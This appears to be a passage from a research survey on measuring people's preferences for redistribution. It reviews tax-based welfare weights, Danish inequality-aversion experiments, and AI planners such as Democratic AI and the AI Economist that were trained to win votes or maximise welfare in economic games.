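Their range for η was 0.3 to 0.6. The tax schedule corresponds to an η of about 0.1 and the transfer programmes to about 0.27. At an η of 0.1, a dollar for someone with twice the income counts for 93 cents, compared with 83 cents at 0.27 and 66 cents at 0.6. Economists therefore seem to infer quite different preferences from the same political system depending on which of its policies they examine. One set of preferences could produce both estimates only if other influences also shaped the policies or the assumed responses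 were wrong.

One such influence may be the political power of people with high incomes. Capozza and Srinivasan calculated how much extra say these people would need for the Architects' preferences to produce the actual tax schedule. They estimated that unequal influence accounts for 44% to 58% of the gap. Because the calculation starts from the gap, it shows how much unequal influence could explain but does not prove that it was a cause. Aversion to government is another possible cause, since the Architects' choices never mentioned a government.

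These explanations lead to different advice. If the rich have too much influence, a designer should trust the experiments more than the tax schedule. If voters dislike government redistribution, the schedule reflects a preference that the experiments did not measure.

A tax schedule may also lag behind public opinion. *Americans' Views of Economic Inequality, Its Causes and Who Should Fix It* (Fry, 2026) reports that, among Americans who think there is too much inequality, the share who want to completely rebuild the economic system has grown since 2019. A tax law passed before that change could not reflect it. But a survey answer about rebuilding the system does not specify a tax rate, so economists cannot easily convert it into welfare weights.

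A legislature may base its tax schedule on the benefit principle rather than on welfare weights. Under this principle, which goes back to Adam Smith, people should pay tax according to what they gain from the state. Ellery and Weinzierl (2026), in *Benefit-Based Taxation can Include Substantial Redistribution*, found that it can justify about as much redistribution as American policy has provided over the past several decades, although economists long thought it could justify little. The inverse-optimum method would still produce welfare weights for such a legislature, even though the legislators had not used them.

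### Donations and two kinds of inequality aversion

Danish records let researchers study individuals rather than national policies, which combine the preferences of millions of people. In *Inequality aversion predicts support for public and private redistribution*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2024) invited about 40,000 Danes aged 20 to 64 to an online experiment, and 23% took part. The researchers could link each participant's choices to their tax records.

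Participants completed 20 tasks in which they chose one of 11 ways to divide money with an anonymous stranger, knowing that one choice would determine real payments. In one task, the options ranged from an equal split of 188 kroner each to 212 kroner for the participant and 112 for the stranger. Choosing the equal split cost the participant 24 kroner and gave the stranger 76 more. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a person prefers the equal split to the other extreme if their guilt parameter, β, is above 0.24.

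Other tasks measured envy. In one, a participant could take 212 kroner while the stranger got 264, or reduce both payoffs to 188. Equality again cost the participant 24 kroner, but this time it also cost the stranger 76. A person prefers it only if their envy parameter, α, is above 0.46. Epper and colleagues ranked people of the same age from 1 to 100 on each kind of aversion.

They predicted that guilt and envy would each increase support for government redistribution, which narrows the gap with both richer and poorer people. But they expected guilt to make people more likely to donate and envy to make them less likely, because donating helps people who have less but leaves the donor further behind people who have more.

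The researchers measured support for government redistribution by asking whether the government should do more to reduce income differences. About 55% agreed, counting those who chose the midpoint of the seven-point scale. They measured donations using the amounts that charities report to the tax agency, which participants could not exaggerate. About 12% had given to humanitarian aid in 2017.

The table shows the estimated difference, in percentage points, between people at the bottom and the top of each scale. The estimates hold constant the other measured characteristics, including education, wealth, age and attitudes to risk.

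| Characteristic | Support for government redistribution | Donating to humanitarian aid |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt (aversion to having more) | +9.8 | +7.9 |
| Envy (aversion to having less) | +9.6 | −5.6 |
| Income | −25.2 | +4.5 |
| Beliefs about the causes of inequality | −41.6 | −7.3 |

All four predictions about guilt and envy were correct. The effects on donations were large, given that only about one person in eight donated. For government redistribution, guilt and envy each mattered more than a third as much as income did. Beliefs about why some people earn more than others mattered over four times as much as either guilt or envy.

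The donation results are especially convincing because they come from tax records, separate from the experiment. Participants answered the question about government right after the experiment, so someone who had just chosen several equal splits may have wanted to sound consistent. The participants were also somewhat richer and better educated than those who declined, but adjusting for this barely changed the results. The tax records leave out informal gifts, such as money for a relative, and the results are correlations, so guilt or envy may not have caused the behaviour.

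A person's choices in the experiment still only weakly predict their politics. Average support is 55%, so a difference of 10 points means that support rises from roughly 50% among people with the least guilt to 60% among those with the most.

Envy should make taxes more popular than gifts, because taxes can reduce the highest incomes. If Americans resemble Danes in this respect, envy would push them to vote for more progressive policies, which is the opposite of the gap that Rodemeier and Sun found. Americans' aversion to government would then have to outweigh their envy.

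A designer with only the donation records might conclude that the most envious people care least about inequality. If the designer had only the survey answers, they could not tell people who want to help the poor from people who want to bring down the rich. Both groups might support the same tax but would disagree about a sharing rule that threw away some of the richest player's coins.

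## Experiments with redistribution rules trained to win votes

Votes on real taxes reflect both people's views about who should have what and their views about the government that collects the money, but a game can leave the government out. A team at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained a neural network to win players' votes in the fund game, then tested the resulting rule on new people. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which the team calls Democratic AI.

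### Two referees and a vote

Groups of four people in Britain and the United States played the fund game online for 34 rounds. In every round, one player received ten coins and the other three each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, an amount that stayed the same throughout. All four decided privately how many coins to pay in. For the first ten rounds they shared the fund equally. A sharing rule presented as "referee" A then divided it for ten rounds, and a different rule, presented as referee B, divided it for ten more. Nobody explained the rules, so players had to work them out from their payouts.

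The players then voted for the referee they wanted to run the last four rounds. Each vote added 25 percentage points to that referee's chance of being chosen, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference. The session lasted 20 to 30 minutes and paid at most £8.

Koster and colleagues tested the learned rule against the three sharing rules from the start of this report, which they named after schools of political philosophy. In the formulas below, a player pays in c coins, which is a fraction f of the coins they have. C and F are the sums of c and f over the four players. In the example, the richer player pays in 5 of 10 coins and the other three each pay in all 4 of theirs, so the fund starts at 17 coins and grows to 27.2.

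| Rule | Payout to a player | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 1.6 × C / 4 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 1.6 × c | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1.6 × C × f / F | 3.9 | 7.8 |

In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute, but the richer player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the others had less. A likely reason is that a richer player who contributes all ten coins can get back fewer than ten. If the others also contribute everything, the formula returns 6.4 coins to the richer player when the others have 2 each, 8.8 when they have 4, and 11.2 when they have 6.

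### Virtual players and their votes

Koster and colleagues trained their virtual players on 4,809 ten-round games from pilot studies, which covered many endowments and sharing rules, including early versions of the learned rule. The virtual players received the results of the latest round and had a memory of earlier ones. The researchers chose the networks' settings by comparing the networks' predictions with the play of 384 other people.

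The virtual players also needed a way to vote. In the pilot studies, the best predictor of a person's vote was the relative payout, which is what the player receives from the fund divided by the player's endowment. The probability of voting for rule A over rule B was therefore

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B)))

where R is the player's relative payout under each rule, added up over ten rounds.

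Suppose rule A pays a player ten more coins in total than rule B. For a player with an endowment of 4, the relative payouts differ by 10/4, or 2.5. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 3.5, which corresponds to a 97% probability of a vote for A. For a player with an endowment of 10, the difference is 1 and the probability is 80%.

The formula thus contains welfare weights, although nobody chose them to express a view about fairness. When two rules pay about the same, an extra coin for the player with 4 coins raises the expected number of votes 2.5 times as much as an extra coin for the player with 10. An isoelastic function with an η of 1, applied to the endowments, would give the same ratio. But the weights shrink quickly once a vote is nearly certain. A second ten coins would raise the poorer player's probability only from 97% to 99.9%, so a network trained to win votes gains more by spreading the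 money across players.

The formula does not include what other players receive, so in Fehr and Schmidt's terms both envy and guilt are zero. Koster and colleagues tried adding the Gini coefficient and the other players' payouts when they analysed the votes from their main experiments, but those models fitted less well. Relative payout was the only measure that significantly predicted votes in the contests with all four rival rules. But the case for preferring it to absolute payout is weaker than this suggests. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the t-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from noise, was 5.3 for absolute payout and 4.2 for relative payout. Absolute payout was also ahead against the libertarian rule.

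The formula also leaves out the coins a player keeps. For example, suppose a richer player is in a group where the others have 4 coins each. Under rule A, the richer player contributes everything and gets back 8.8 coins a round, ending with 88. Under rule B, the same player keeps everything, gets nothing from the fund and ends with 100. The formula gives a probability above 99.9% that the player votes for A, although B leaves the player 12 coins better off. Training a network on this formula can therefore favour rules that draw coins into the fund even when the contributor loses by it.

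### Training against the strongest rival

Before training the network, Koster and colleagues looked for the rule that would be hardest to beat. They wrote a formula with two adjustable numbers. One set how much a player's payout depended on their own contribution rather than other people's, and the other set whether contributions counted in coins or as fractions of endowments. All three simple rules are special cases of this formula.

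The virtual players then voted between pairs of rules from across the range. The liberal egalitarian rule won every contest, with about 65% of the votes against rules that ignored a player's own contribution, but only 53% against the libertarian rule and 51% against an even mixture of the two. The votes contained no cycles, so there was a clear winner to train against.

The network that set the payouts took each player's endowment, contribution and fractional contribution in the current round and produced four shares that added up to 1. It had no memory of earlier rounds and treated all four seats alike. In each training step, a program simulated 512 games under the network's rule and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule, paired them up, and calculated how many of the 2,048 virtual players could be expected to vote for the network's rule. It then adjusted the network to raise that number.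 Training ran for 10,000 steps.

A payout affects votes by changing the player's relative payout immediately and everyone's contributions in later rounds. The program could calculate the first effect exactly. Virtual players contribute whole coins, so for the second effect it had to estimate how a change in payouts would alter the probability of each contribution. With both effects included, the network could learn that giving a free rider nothing lowers that player's relative payout now but may bring more coins into the fund later.

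Human votes played only a small part in the training. They determined which variable went into the voting formula, and Koster and colleagues report that a wide range of slopes around 1.4 led to similar rules. Apart from that, the network maximised a function of simulated payouts. It was still unknown whether people would vote for the resulting rule.

### What people voted for

The network learned a rule close to the liberal egalitarian one, except that players got almost nothing back unless they contributed about half of their endowment. Because the network had no memory, Koster and colleagues could plot the whole rule as a surface showing the richer player's share of the fund for every combination of contributions.

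New groups of people then played under the learned rule and one of its rivals. The table shows the learned rule's share of the votes, with the share predicted using virtual players in brackets where available.

| Coins for each poorer player | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against rule trained on rational players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8% (60.5%) | 62.2% (60.6%) | 43.5% (51.3%) | 55.4% |
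| 4 | 70.3% (61.7%) | 66.7% (54.6%) | 51.8% (51.0%) | 51.4% |
| 6 | 62.8% (64.4%) | 58.3% (53.0%) | 58.2% (51.6%) | 66.7% |
| 8 | 68.8% (64.2%) | 57.5% (52.3%) | 51.1% (51.5%) | 64.5% |
| 10 | 70.7% (67.5%) | 59.8% (52.1%) | 64.5% (51.9%) | 48.0% |
| All groups, as published | 66.2% | 60.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% |

The learned rule clearly beat the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was much smaller, and may be slightly smaller than published. Koster and colleagues report 951 votes out of 1,744, but the counts for the five endowments add up to 1,768. The larger total also fits the number of participants across the experiments and would make the share 53.8%.

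Much of that lead came from groups in which everyone had 10 coins. Where the poorer players had only 2 coins each, most people preferred the liberal egalitarian rule. Koster and colleagues combine the two most unequal conditions, which gives the network's rule 47.4% of the vote, and conclude that the two rules were about equally popular. Either way, the network's rule was no more popular than a simple formula in the groups where redistribution mattered most.

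The virtual players correctly predicted the winner in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but always picking the learned rule would have done as well. They were worse at predicting the margins. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, they predicted that the learned rule would win between 51.0% and 51.9% of the vote for every endowment, whereas its real share ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%. With about 90 groups per endowment, some of that spread must be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the gap of nearly 13 points between the predicted and real shares under equal endowments. The virtual players were good enough to train a popular rule, but not to predict how its popularity would vary with the endowment.

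### Rational players and human referees

Collecting thousands of human games is expensive, so Koster and colleagues also trained a network without them, replacing the virtual players with simulated players who adjusted their contributions each round to raise their own earnings. These "rational" players voted by the same formula as the virtual ones, so the training of the two networks differed only in the model of how people contribute.

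When endowments were unequal, the second network learned to pay most of the fund to the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. With real people, the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, and 57.2% of the 736 participants preferred the rule trained on virtual players. The two rules did about equally well when endowments were equal. The model of contributions therefore seems to matter most when a rule takes from some players to give to others, because the rule's success depends on how much the players it takes from will tolerate.

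In the last test, Koster and colleagues compared the network with human referees. They recruited 61 former players as referees, trained them for up to an hour, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. The referees practised on three games with virtual players before dividing the fund for real groups, in which one player had 10 coins and the others had 4. The researchers delayed the network's decisions to match human response times, so that voters would not favour the faster referee. Of the 244 new players, 62.4% voted for the network's rule.

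The human referees responded less to contributions than the network did. They were more reluctant to give the richer player a low payout, and did not reward poorer players enough for contributing most of the little they had. The referees had practised on only three games, while the network had trained on millions, but Koster and colleagues reply that people bring a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair treatment to the task. That experience may have been a handicap, because the referees were paid for votes and a sense of fairness might have kept them from leaving a player with nothing, even if doing so would have won votes.

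### Fairness or personal gain

After voting, players answered seven questions comparing the two referees. They said which one would be fairer, which would make everyone better off, which would make the majority better off, and which would make them personally better off. They also said which was better at encouraging collaboration, which was more lenient, and which was more transparent or predictable.

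Every answer except the one about leniency predicted how people had voted, and the answer about personal gain was by far the strongest predictor. Its t-statistic was about 26, while Koster and colleagues report only that those of the other predictors, including fairness, were above 4. They conclude that people voted mostly, but not exclusively, out of self-interest.

The questions came straight after the vote, so some people may have given answers that justified their choice. For someone who cares mainly about money, being asked which referee would earn them more in the next game is also almost the same as being asked how they voted. The answers also overlap, because a player who earned more under a rule may sincerely think it fairer. Still, these votes followed the voters' own gains, unlike a spectator's choices, and that matters to anyone who uses them as evidence of people's views on fairness.

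Three of the four players usually had the smaller endowment, so a rule could win by serving their interests as far as the richer player's willingness to contribute allowed. Such a rule may look fair, but researchers cannot tell from the votes alone whether anyone chose it because it seemed fair.

The way the screens presented payouts may also have favoured the learned rule. In the first ten rounds, everyone shared the fund equally. In later rounds, the screen showed those equal shares first and then the amounts after the referee had acted. A strict egalitarian referee therefore seemed to do nothing, and many groups had already seen contributions fall in the first ten rounds. Koster and colleagues checked part of this concern by adding a block of libertarian sharing after the equal one. Results in the conditions they tested were almost identical, and people still preferred the learned rule.

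### A rule that competes with itself

Democratic AI depends on virtual players behaving as people would under a rule that no one has tried. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this as a paradox, because the rule and the model of people each depend on the other.

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, addressed the problem by collecting data in stages. They began with an untrained network, which divided the fund arbitrarily. Groups of four played two games under it and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers trained virtual players on these games, used those players to improve the network, and then recruited new people to play under the improved version. After seven rounds and 1,656 participants, further training gained almost no extra votes in simulation.

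In each round, both games used the same rule, so any differences between them came from how people happened to behave. Suppose contributions were high in one game and low in the other, and three of the four players voted for the first. The vote model would learn that features of the first game attract votes. The network then competed against a copy of itself for the virtual players' votes, and gradually made games with features that attracted votes more common. Unlike Democratic AI, this method needs no outside opponent such as the liberal egalitarian rule.

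Balaguer and colleagues also fitted the virtual players' voting rule to the data. Their model took 120 numbers from each game: the endowment, contribution and payout of each of the four players in each of the ten rounds. It multiplied each number by a weight and added the results to get a score. The difference between the two games' scores then gave the probability of a vote, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The model could therefore represent voters who care about what others receive. But unlike Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a weighted sum cannot represent a dislike of receiving either more or less than others.

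The votes are also limited evidence of which rules people prefer. When two games use the same rule, a player's choice between them reflects how the group behaved and may not show any preference about the rule. The researchers assume that if players like a feature of a game that arose by chance, they would also like it if a rule were designed to produce it.

A designer who moves too far from the data between rounds will train on unrealistic behaviour, but one who moves too cautiously will need many more rounds. Balaguer and colleagues limited each early round to 2,000 training steps and allowed 10,000 in the last. The whole study cost about $40,000.

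People's behaviour appeared to change as the rule changed. Virtual players trained on the first two rounds of data made errors about 23% larger on the fourth round's games than virtual players trained on all four rounds. Adding the third round's data reduced the gap to about 14%. Some of the gap arose because the players trained on all four rounds had learned from more games, including the fourth-round games used for the comparison. But the pattern is what one would expect if people adapt to a new rule, so a model of how people behaved under an old rule may predict poorly under a new one.

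In the final test, the rule won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, narrowly missing the usual standard for statistical significance (the p-value was just under 0.06). The method used 1,242 games, about a quarter as many as Democratic AI, and produced a similar rule. The rule also became harsher over successive versions. In groups where the poorer players each had 8 coins and paid in 2, a richer player who paid in nothing got about 17% of the fund under the fourth version and 6.1% under the seventh.

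Two networks with different starting points and different models of voting both ended up punishing low contributions, so the punishment is less likely to be just an artifact of the 1.4 formula. However, both studies used the same game, with the same growth factor and similar participants.

The staged approach tests every unfinished version of the rule on real people. This does little harm in a game about coins, but Balaguer and colleagues say the method in its present form suits only situations where such exploration is safe. They suggest training on simulated data first, so that people never encounter the worst versions. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a related study that trained a planner entirely on simulated players who learned as they played. The resulting rule also worked with new human groups, so human data may not always be necessary. But the rule trained on rational players in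 Democratic AI shows how a planner trained on simulated players can go wrong.

### Who voted, and on what

The players in both studies were crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online. Koster and colleagues recorded no personal information for Democratic AI, so nobody can compare the participants with the general population or reweight their votes to match it. Tacchetti and colleagues mention carefully chosen stakeholders and randomly selected representatives as alternatives to crowdworkers.

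Chance also decided who received ten coins, so no player was richer because of work or poorer because of bad decisions. Cappelen and colleagues found that people's ideas of a fair division depend on how much of the income is due to luck, so votes in this game are weak evidence of how people would want to divide earnings.

Each player had only ten rounds to get to know a rule. With more rounds, players might come to accept a rule they disliked at first, or find a way to exploit it. People may also judge a rule differently after reading a description of it than after playing under it. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that some learned rules may be impossible to put into words, and that the results would depend on which description the researchers wrote. Voters, however, usually learn about real policies from descriptions, and few have lived under two tax systems in quick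 succession before choosing between them.

In reply to the concern about majority rule, Koster and colleagues say that the minority in their game was the better-off player, as in most societies, and that a designer could add protections for minorities to the training objective. The richer player in their game could also respond to harsh treatment by keeping the coins, a protection that minorities in other settings might not have.

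Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling the method democratic. They see it as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy also involves leadership, organised groups and public debate. Their most relevant point for measuring preferences is that people may change their minds when they deliberate. The method counts votes after ten silent rounds, so it takes preferences as they are. If the four players had been able to talk, the richer one might have explained why a rule made contributing pointless, and the others might have voted differently.

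Koster and colleagues say their method is a way to develop policies, and that elected people should decide whether to adopt them. Jan Balaguer told Vice, in *Google's 'Democratic AI' Is Better at Redistributing Wealth Than America*, that the work was fundamental research "explored in a toy domain". In their 2025 review, Tacchetti and colleagues concede more to the critics, accepting that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy. They hope that language models will help people to deliberate as well as vote. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* explores that possibility, including whether an AI mediator could make discussion workable in very large groups.

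### Would people accept a rule from a machine?

The voters in Democratic AI did not know that one of their referees was a neural network. Koster and colleagues note that players might have preferred a human referee if they had known. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 65.8% of respondents said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. A vote between unlabelled referees cannot detect this stated preference about who makes the rules, which is compatible with liking a particular rule that a machine designed.

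Newer experiments try to measure such an aversion with real money. In *Human Oversight and Aversion to AI Redistributive Decisions*, workers earn money, a spectator redistributes it between two of them, and a reviewer can then change the result. Paoli (2026), in *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions*, registered a second study in August 2026 in which reviewers also learn whether the original inequality came from merit or luck, so they can recognise a division that conflicts with their own idea of fairness. If reviewers overrule an AI more often than a human who made the same division, the difference would reflect their attitude to the decision-maker rather than the outcome.

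### Language models in place of voters

Later work by the DeepMind group kept the virtual players but did not use votes. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to maximise the players' total return instead. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) compares a learned planner with equal and proportional sharing among simulated players connected in a network.

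*LLM Economist* (2025) also uses elections, but with language models as both voters and candidates. In each simulated tax year, candidates publish their reasoning and a proposed tax schedule, and the other agents elect one of them by majority to reset the taxes. Welfare rose sharply when the agents elected someone with an exceptionally good policy and drifted when a poor policy won. In some runs, the majority exploited the minority. Unlike the players in the fund game, who chose between rules they had experienced, these agents choose between descriptions of policies, as real voters usually do.

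Language models could make this research much cheaper. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that a set of auction experiments with one model cost under $400, compared with roughly $15,000 for a similar study with people. But it cautions that an effect found in simulated bidders needs separate validation before anyone assumes it holds for people.

*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that simulated agents were less averse to losses than people and placed less value on future rewards. In a fund game, low loss aversion could make a rule that confiscates small contributions look more acceptable than it would be to people. Impatience could make agents keep their coins when real players would contribute now to earn more later. A designer could check for both errors under familiar rules by comparing the simulations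 with existing human games, but would still have to recruit people to play under a rule that nobody has tried.

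## Experiments with economic rules trained on a fixed welfare measure

A planner trained on votes learns which rules people like, without anyone having to define a good outcome in advance. Researchers can instead choose a formula for social welfare, train a planner to maximise it, and then find out whether people approve of the resulting rule. The formula can protect interests that a majority would ignore, but the training gives the planner no signal when people dislike what it does.

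### Equality times productivity

The best-known early example is the tax planner in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), from the software company Salesforce. In its simulated world, four workers gather wood and stone, trade and build houses for coins. Some workers earn more from a house than others. Each wants coins and dislikes labour, and none cares what the others have. The planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of every tax year, and the workers share the revenue equally.

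Zheng and colleagues scored each economy by multiplying its total income by its equality, which they defined as 1 minus the Gini coefficient. An economy with 100 coins and a Gini coefficient of 0.4 scores 100 × 0.6 = 60. A fall in income to 80 coins would improve the planner's score only if the Gini coefficient dropped below 0.25, because 80 × 0.75 is also 60. The researchers chose this trade-off themselves, without a survey or a vote.

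The workers and the planner both learned by trial and error. Workers who face high taxes before they have learned to earn much may learn that work is never worthwhile, so the researchers first trained them without taxes and then gradually raised the maximum tax rate from 10% to 100%. The final score was 16% higher than under a tax schedule based on Emmanuel Saez's formula, which extends the top-rate formula used in the inverse-optimum method to every income level. Equality was 47% higher and total income 11% lower than in an economy without taxes.

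In a revised version of the study, also called *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) reported gains over the Saez schedule of 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. This comparison favours the planner, because the researchers judged it on the score it was trained to maximise, equality times productivity, which Saez's formula does not maximise. On a weighted sum of the workers' utilities, which is closer to what the formula is meant to maximise, the gain was 8% with four workers and 2% with ten.

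Part of the gain came from effects that Saez's formula leaves out, because it assumes that one person's response to a tax does not change what others earn. When the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins went up, the two least skilled workers earned less, even though their incomes were below that bracket. This happened because the most skilled worker bought less wood and stone from them, and the price fell.

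### High rates on low incomes

In the main four-worker economy of the 2022 version, Zheng and colleagues report that this planner set its highest tax rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and low rates on incomes just below and above that range. Tacchetti and colleagues described its rates as highest for people on low incomes and thought hardly any government would consider them, but that description does not fit every schedule the planner learned.

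High tax rates on low incomes can also be less harsh than they look. Suppose four workers earn 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins, and each pays 60% in tax. The planner collects 120 coins and gives each worker 30, so the poorest ends up with 34 coins instead of 10. A high rate on the lowest bracket also raises money effectively, because everyone with a higher income pays it too, without reducing what they keep of each extra coin they earn.

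But the poorest worker in this example keeps only 40% of any extra coin they earn. Someone who believes that effort should be rewarded may object to this even if they gain from the tax. The planner's score could not reflect that objection because it depended only on incomes.

Zheng and colleagues could not easily defend the tax schedules. Repeated training in the same simulated world led to similar rates, but different worlds led to quite different ones, and the researchers say that the economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the rates. A taxpayer could still work out what they owed from the schedule without knowing why the planner chose it, and people may care about either kind of knowledge.

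### Testing the taxes on people

In the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues also tested one of the learned schedules on Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Groups of four played the building game in five-minute rounds under no taxes, US federal rates, the Saez schedule and the learned schedule, in random order. Each participant received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10, which depended on their coins after tax and the labour they had performed.

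The researchers had to remove trading from the game because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough, and they divided the income thresholds by three because people produced less than the simulated workers. The screen showed the tax schedule and the number of houses a player could still build at a profit that year. According to Zheng and colleagues, this aid helped people understand the game and made the results less variable.

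In the first batch of games, equality times productivity was about as high under the learned schedule as under the Saez schedule. The only alternative that the learned schedule significantly beat was having no taxes. In the second batch, the researchers reported a different measure, which gave more weight to players who ended with fewer coins. The learned schedule beat all three alternatives on this measure.

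These results are hard to interpret. The researchers dropped 14 of 125 games, those in which the group earned under 1,000 coins, because connection problems or inactive players had spoiled some of them. But total income is half of the score, so if a tax discouraged people from working, this filter could have removed the games that showed it. The analysis of the first batch also treated each participant as a separate observation, although four people played in each game.

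People also blocked each other's access to wood and stone and sometimes trapped other players in corners, which the simulated workers had not done. Tacchetti and colleagues mention the human data only in a footnote, where they call the results "somewhat equivocal". The exit survey covered strategy, reasons for winning or losing, and anything confusing, but not which tax people preferred, so it doesn't show whether people would approve of the learned taxes.

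### A pool that can run dry

In a later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) did ask people what they thought of the rule. They trained a planner to manage a shared resource and tested it in several experiments. In total, 4,952 people in Britain and the United States took part, including those who played the games used for training.

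In the game, four players depend on a field that holds at most 200 flowers. Each round, a "manager" offers every player some flowers, and each player decides how many to keep as earnings and how many to return. Returned flowers increase in number by 40% and go back into the field. If the flowers run out, nobody earns anything more.

Suppose the manager always hands out the whole field in equal shares. If everyone returns five sevenths of their 50 flowers, the field grows back to 200, and the group keeps about 57 flowers a round, or almost 2,300 over 40 rounds. If everyone keeps half, the field shrinks by 30% each round and the group never earns more than 333 flowers in total. But any one player earns more in the current round by keeping everything. To discourage players from waiting until the last round and then keeping everything, the researchers did not tell them how long the game would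 last and paid them for their earnings up to a randomly chosen round.

The researchers trained the planner to maximise the total number of flowers that the four players kept over the whole game. This total does not depend on who gets the flowers, so it corresponds to an inequality aversion (η) of zero. They trained the planner with virtual players, which had been trained on 537 human games. Unlike the network in Democratic AI, the planner had a memory of earlier rounds.

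For comparison, the researchers used rules that offer player i

e = w × R / 4 + (1 − w) × R × c / C

where R is the number of flowers in the field, c is what the player returned in the previous round and C is what all four returned. If w is 1, everyone gets an equal offer. If w is 0, offers are proportional to past returns. A mixed rule used a w of 0.5. Under the proportional rule, a player who returns nothing once gets no more offers, and so can never return anything again.

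In the first experiment, 40 groups played under each rule. The last column of the table shows the inequality in the players' total earnings.

| Rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| Trained network | 65% | About 36% | Just over 0.2 |

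The equal and mixed rules had low Gini coefficients because most of their groups emptied the field and everyone earned little. Total earnings were higher under the proportional rule, but the gains went mainly to players who had not dropped out. Koster and colleagues report that groups under the network earned about 150% more in total than groups under the proportional rule, with less inequality. Results varied a lot between groups, and the test statistic implies that a random group under the network would out-earn one under the proportional rule about 71% of the time.

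The network was only slightly better than the mixed rule at keeping all four players in the game to the end. Its main advantage was sustaining high earnings. In the games that lasted, groups that earned more tended to share their earnings more equally, although the researchers had not trained the network for equality.

### Leaving players out and letting them back in

When a player returned too little, the network often stopped making them offers, usually for one to five rounds, and then brought them back with a generous offer. The researchers compare this to strategies in repeated games that punish and forgive quickly. A player's large return usually came after a generous offer, so the network seems to have encouraged cooperation rather than just rewarding it.

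It was also stricter when flowers were scarce. In simulations, the researchers gave the network false information about the size of the field. When they entered a tenth of the true size, the network behaved much like the proportional rule, and when they exaggerated the size, its offers became more equal.

Temporarily excluding a player barely reduces the group's total earnings if the field recovers, so a planner that maximises total earnings has no reason to avoid it. The excluded player goes several rounds without income. In the game, this means losing a few pence, but a benefit system that suspended someone's income for the same reason could leave them unable to pay for food or rent. Total earnings would not reflect this harm unless the person also became less productive.

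### A rule simple enough to explain

The network's decisions depended on the whole history of a game, so the researchers looked for a formula that would do roughly the same thing. Their "interpolating" rule uses the formula above but lets w depend on the number of flowers in the field:

w = (R / 200)^22

They chose the exponent of 22 because it produced the highest earnings with virtual players. The table shows what the formula would offer a player who returned nothing in the previous round, assuming the other three returned equal amounts.

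| Flowers in the field | w | Offer to the player who returned nothing | Offer to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 58.2 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 58.5 |
| 160 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 53.2 |

Players can return only whole flowers, so an offer below 1 shuts them out. Under this formula, a player who has returned nothing stays out until the field reaches about 169 flowers. If the field holds 160 and the other three players return 80% of their offers, the field recovers to about 179 in the next round and 196 in the round after that, when the excluded player is offered about 30. So the simple rule also excludes people briefly, even though it uses no information from before the last round.

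A second experiment compared the network, the interpolating rule and the proportional rule. Players earned more under the network and the interpolating rule than under the proportional rule, and their earnings did not differ significantly between the first two. The interpolating rule had the lowest Gini coefficient. The virtual players had predicted these results well, even though their training data contained no games under the interpolating rule.

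### Higher earnings, lower ratings

The researchers then trained new virtual players on all the games collected so far and used these players to train a second network. In the third experiment, 80 groups played under this network and 80 under the interpolating rule. Groups under the network earned significantly more in total, but those under the interpolating rule shared their earnings more equally.

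The groups differed more clearly in equality than in earnings. The test statistics imply that a random group under the network would earn more than a random group under the simple rule about 61% of the time, and that the group under the simple rule would have the lower Gini coefficient about 76% of the time.

Afterwards, players rated their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale. The statements covered whether the manager's policy was fair, easy to understand and encouraged people to contribute, whether players were satisfied with their earnings, and whether they would like to play with the same manager again. The interpolating rule scored higher on fairness, clarity and encouraging cooperation, and its players were keener to play with it again. Koster and colleagues conclude that players "unequivocally preferred" it.

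However, each group rated only the manager it had played with, so nobody chose between the two rules, and the ratings had no effect on what happened next. Because the researchers assigned groups at random, the gap is unlikely to come from differences between the players. But a player who wanted the network's manager replaced did not know what the alternative was, or that it would probably earn the group less. In Democratic AI, by contrast, players tried both rules and then voted with money at stake. The ratings are stated preferences about one rule at a time, so they do not show that people would give up money to play under the simpler one.

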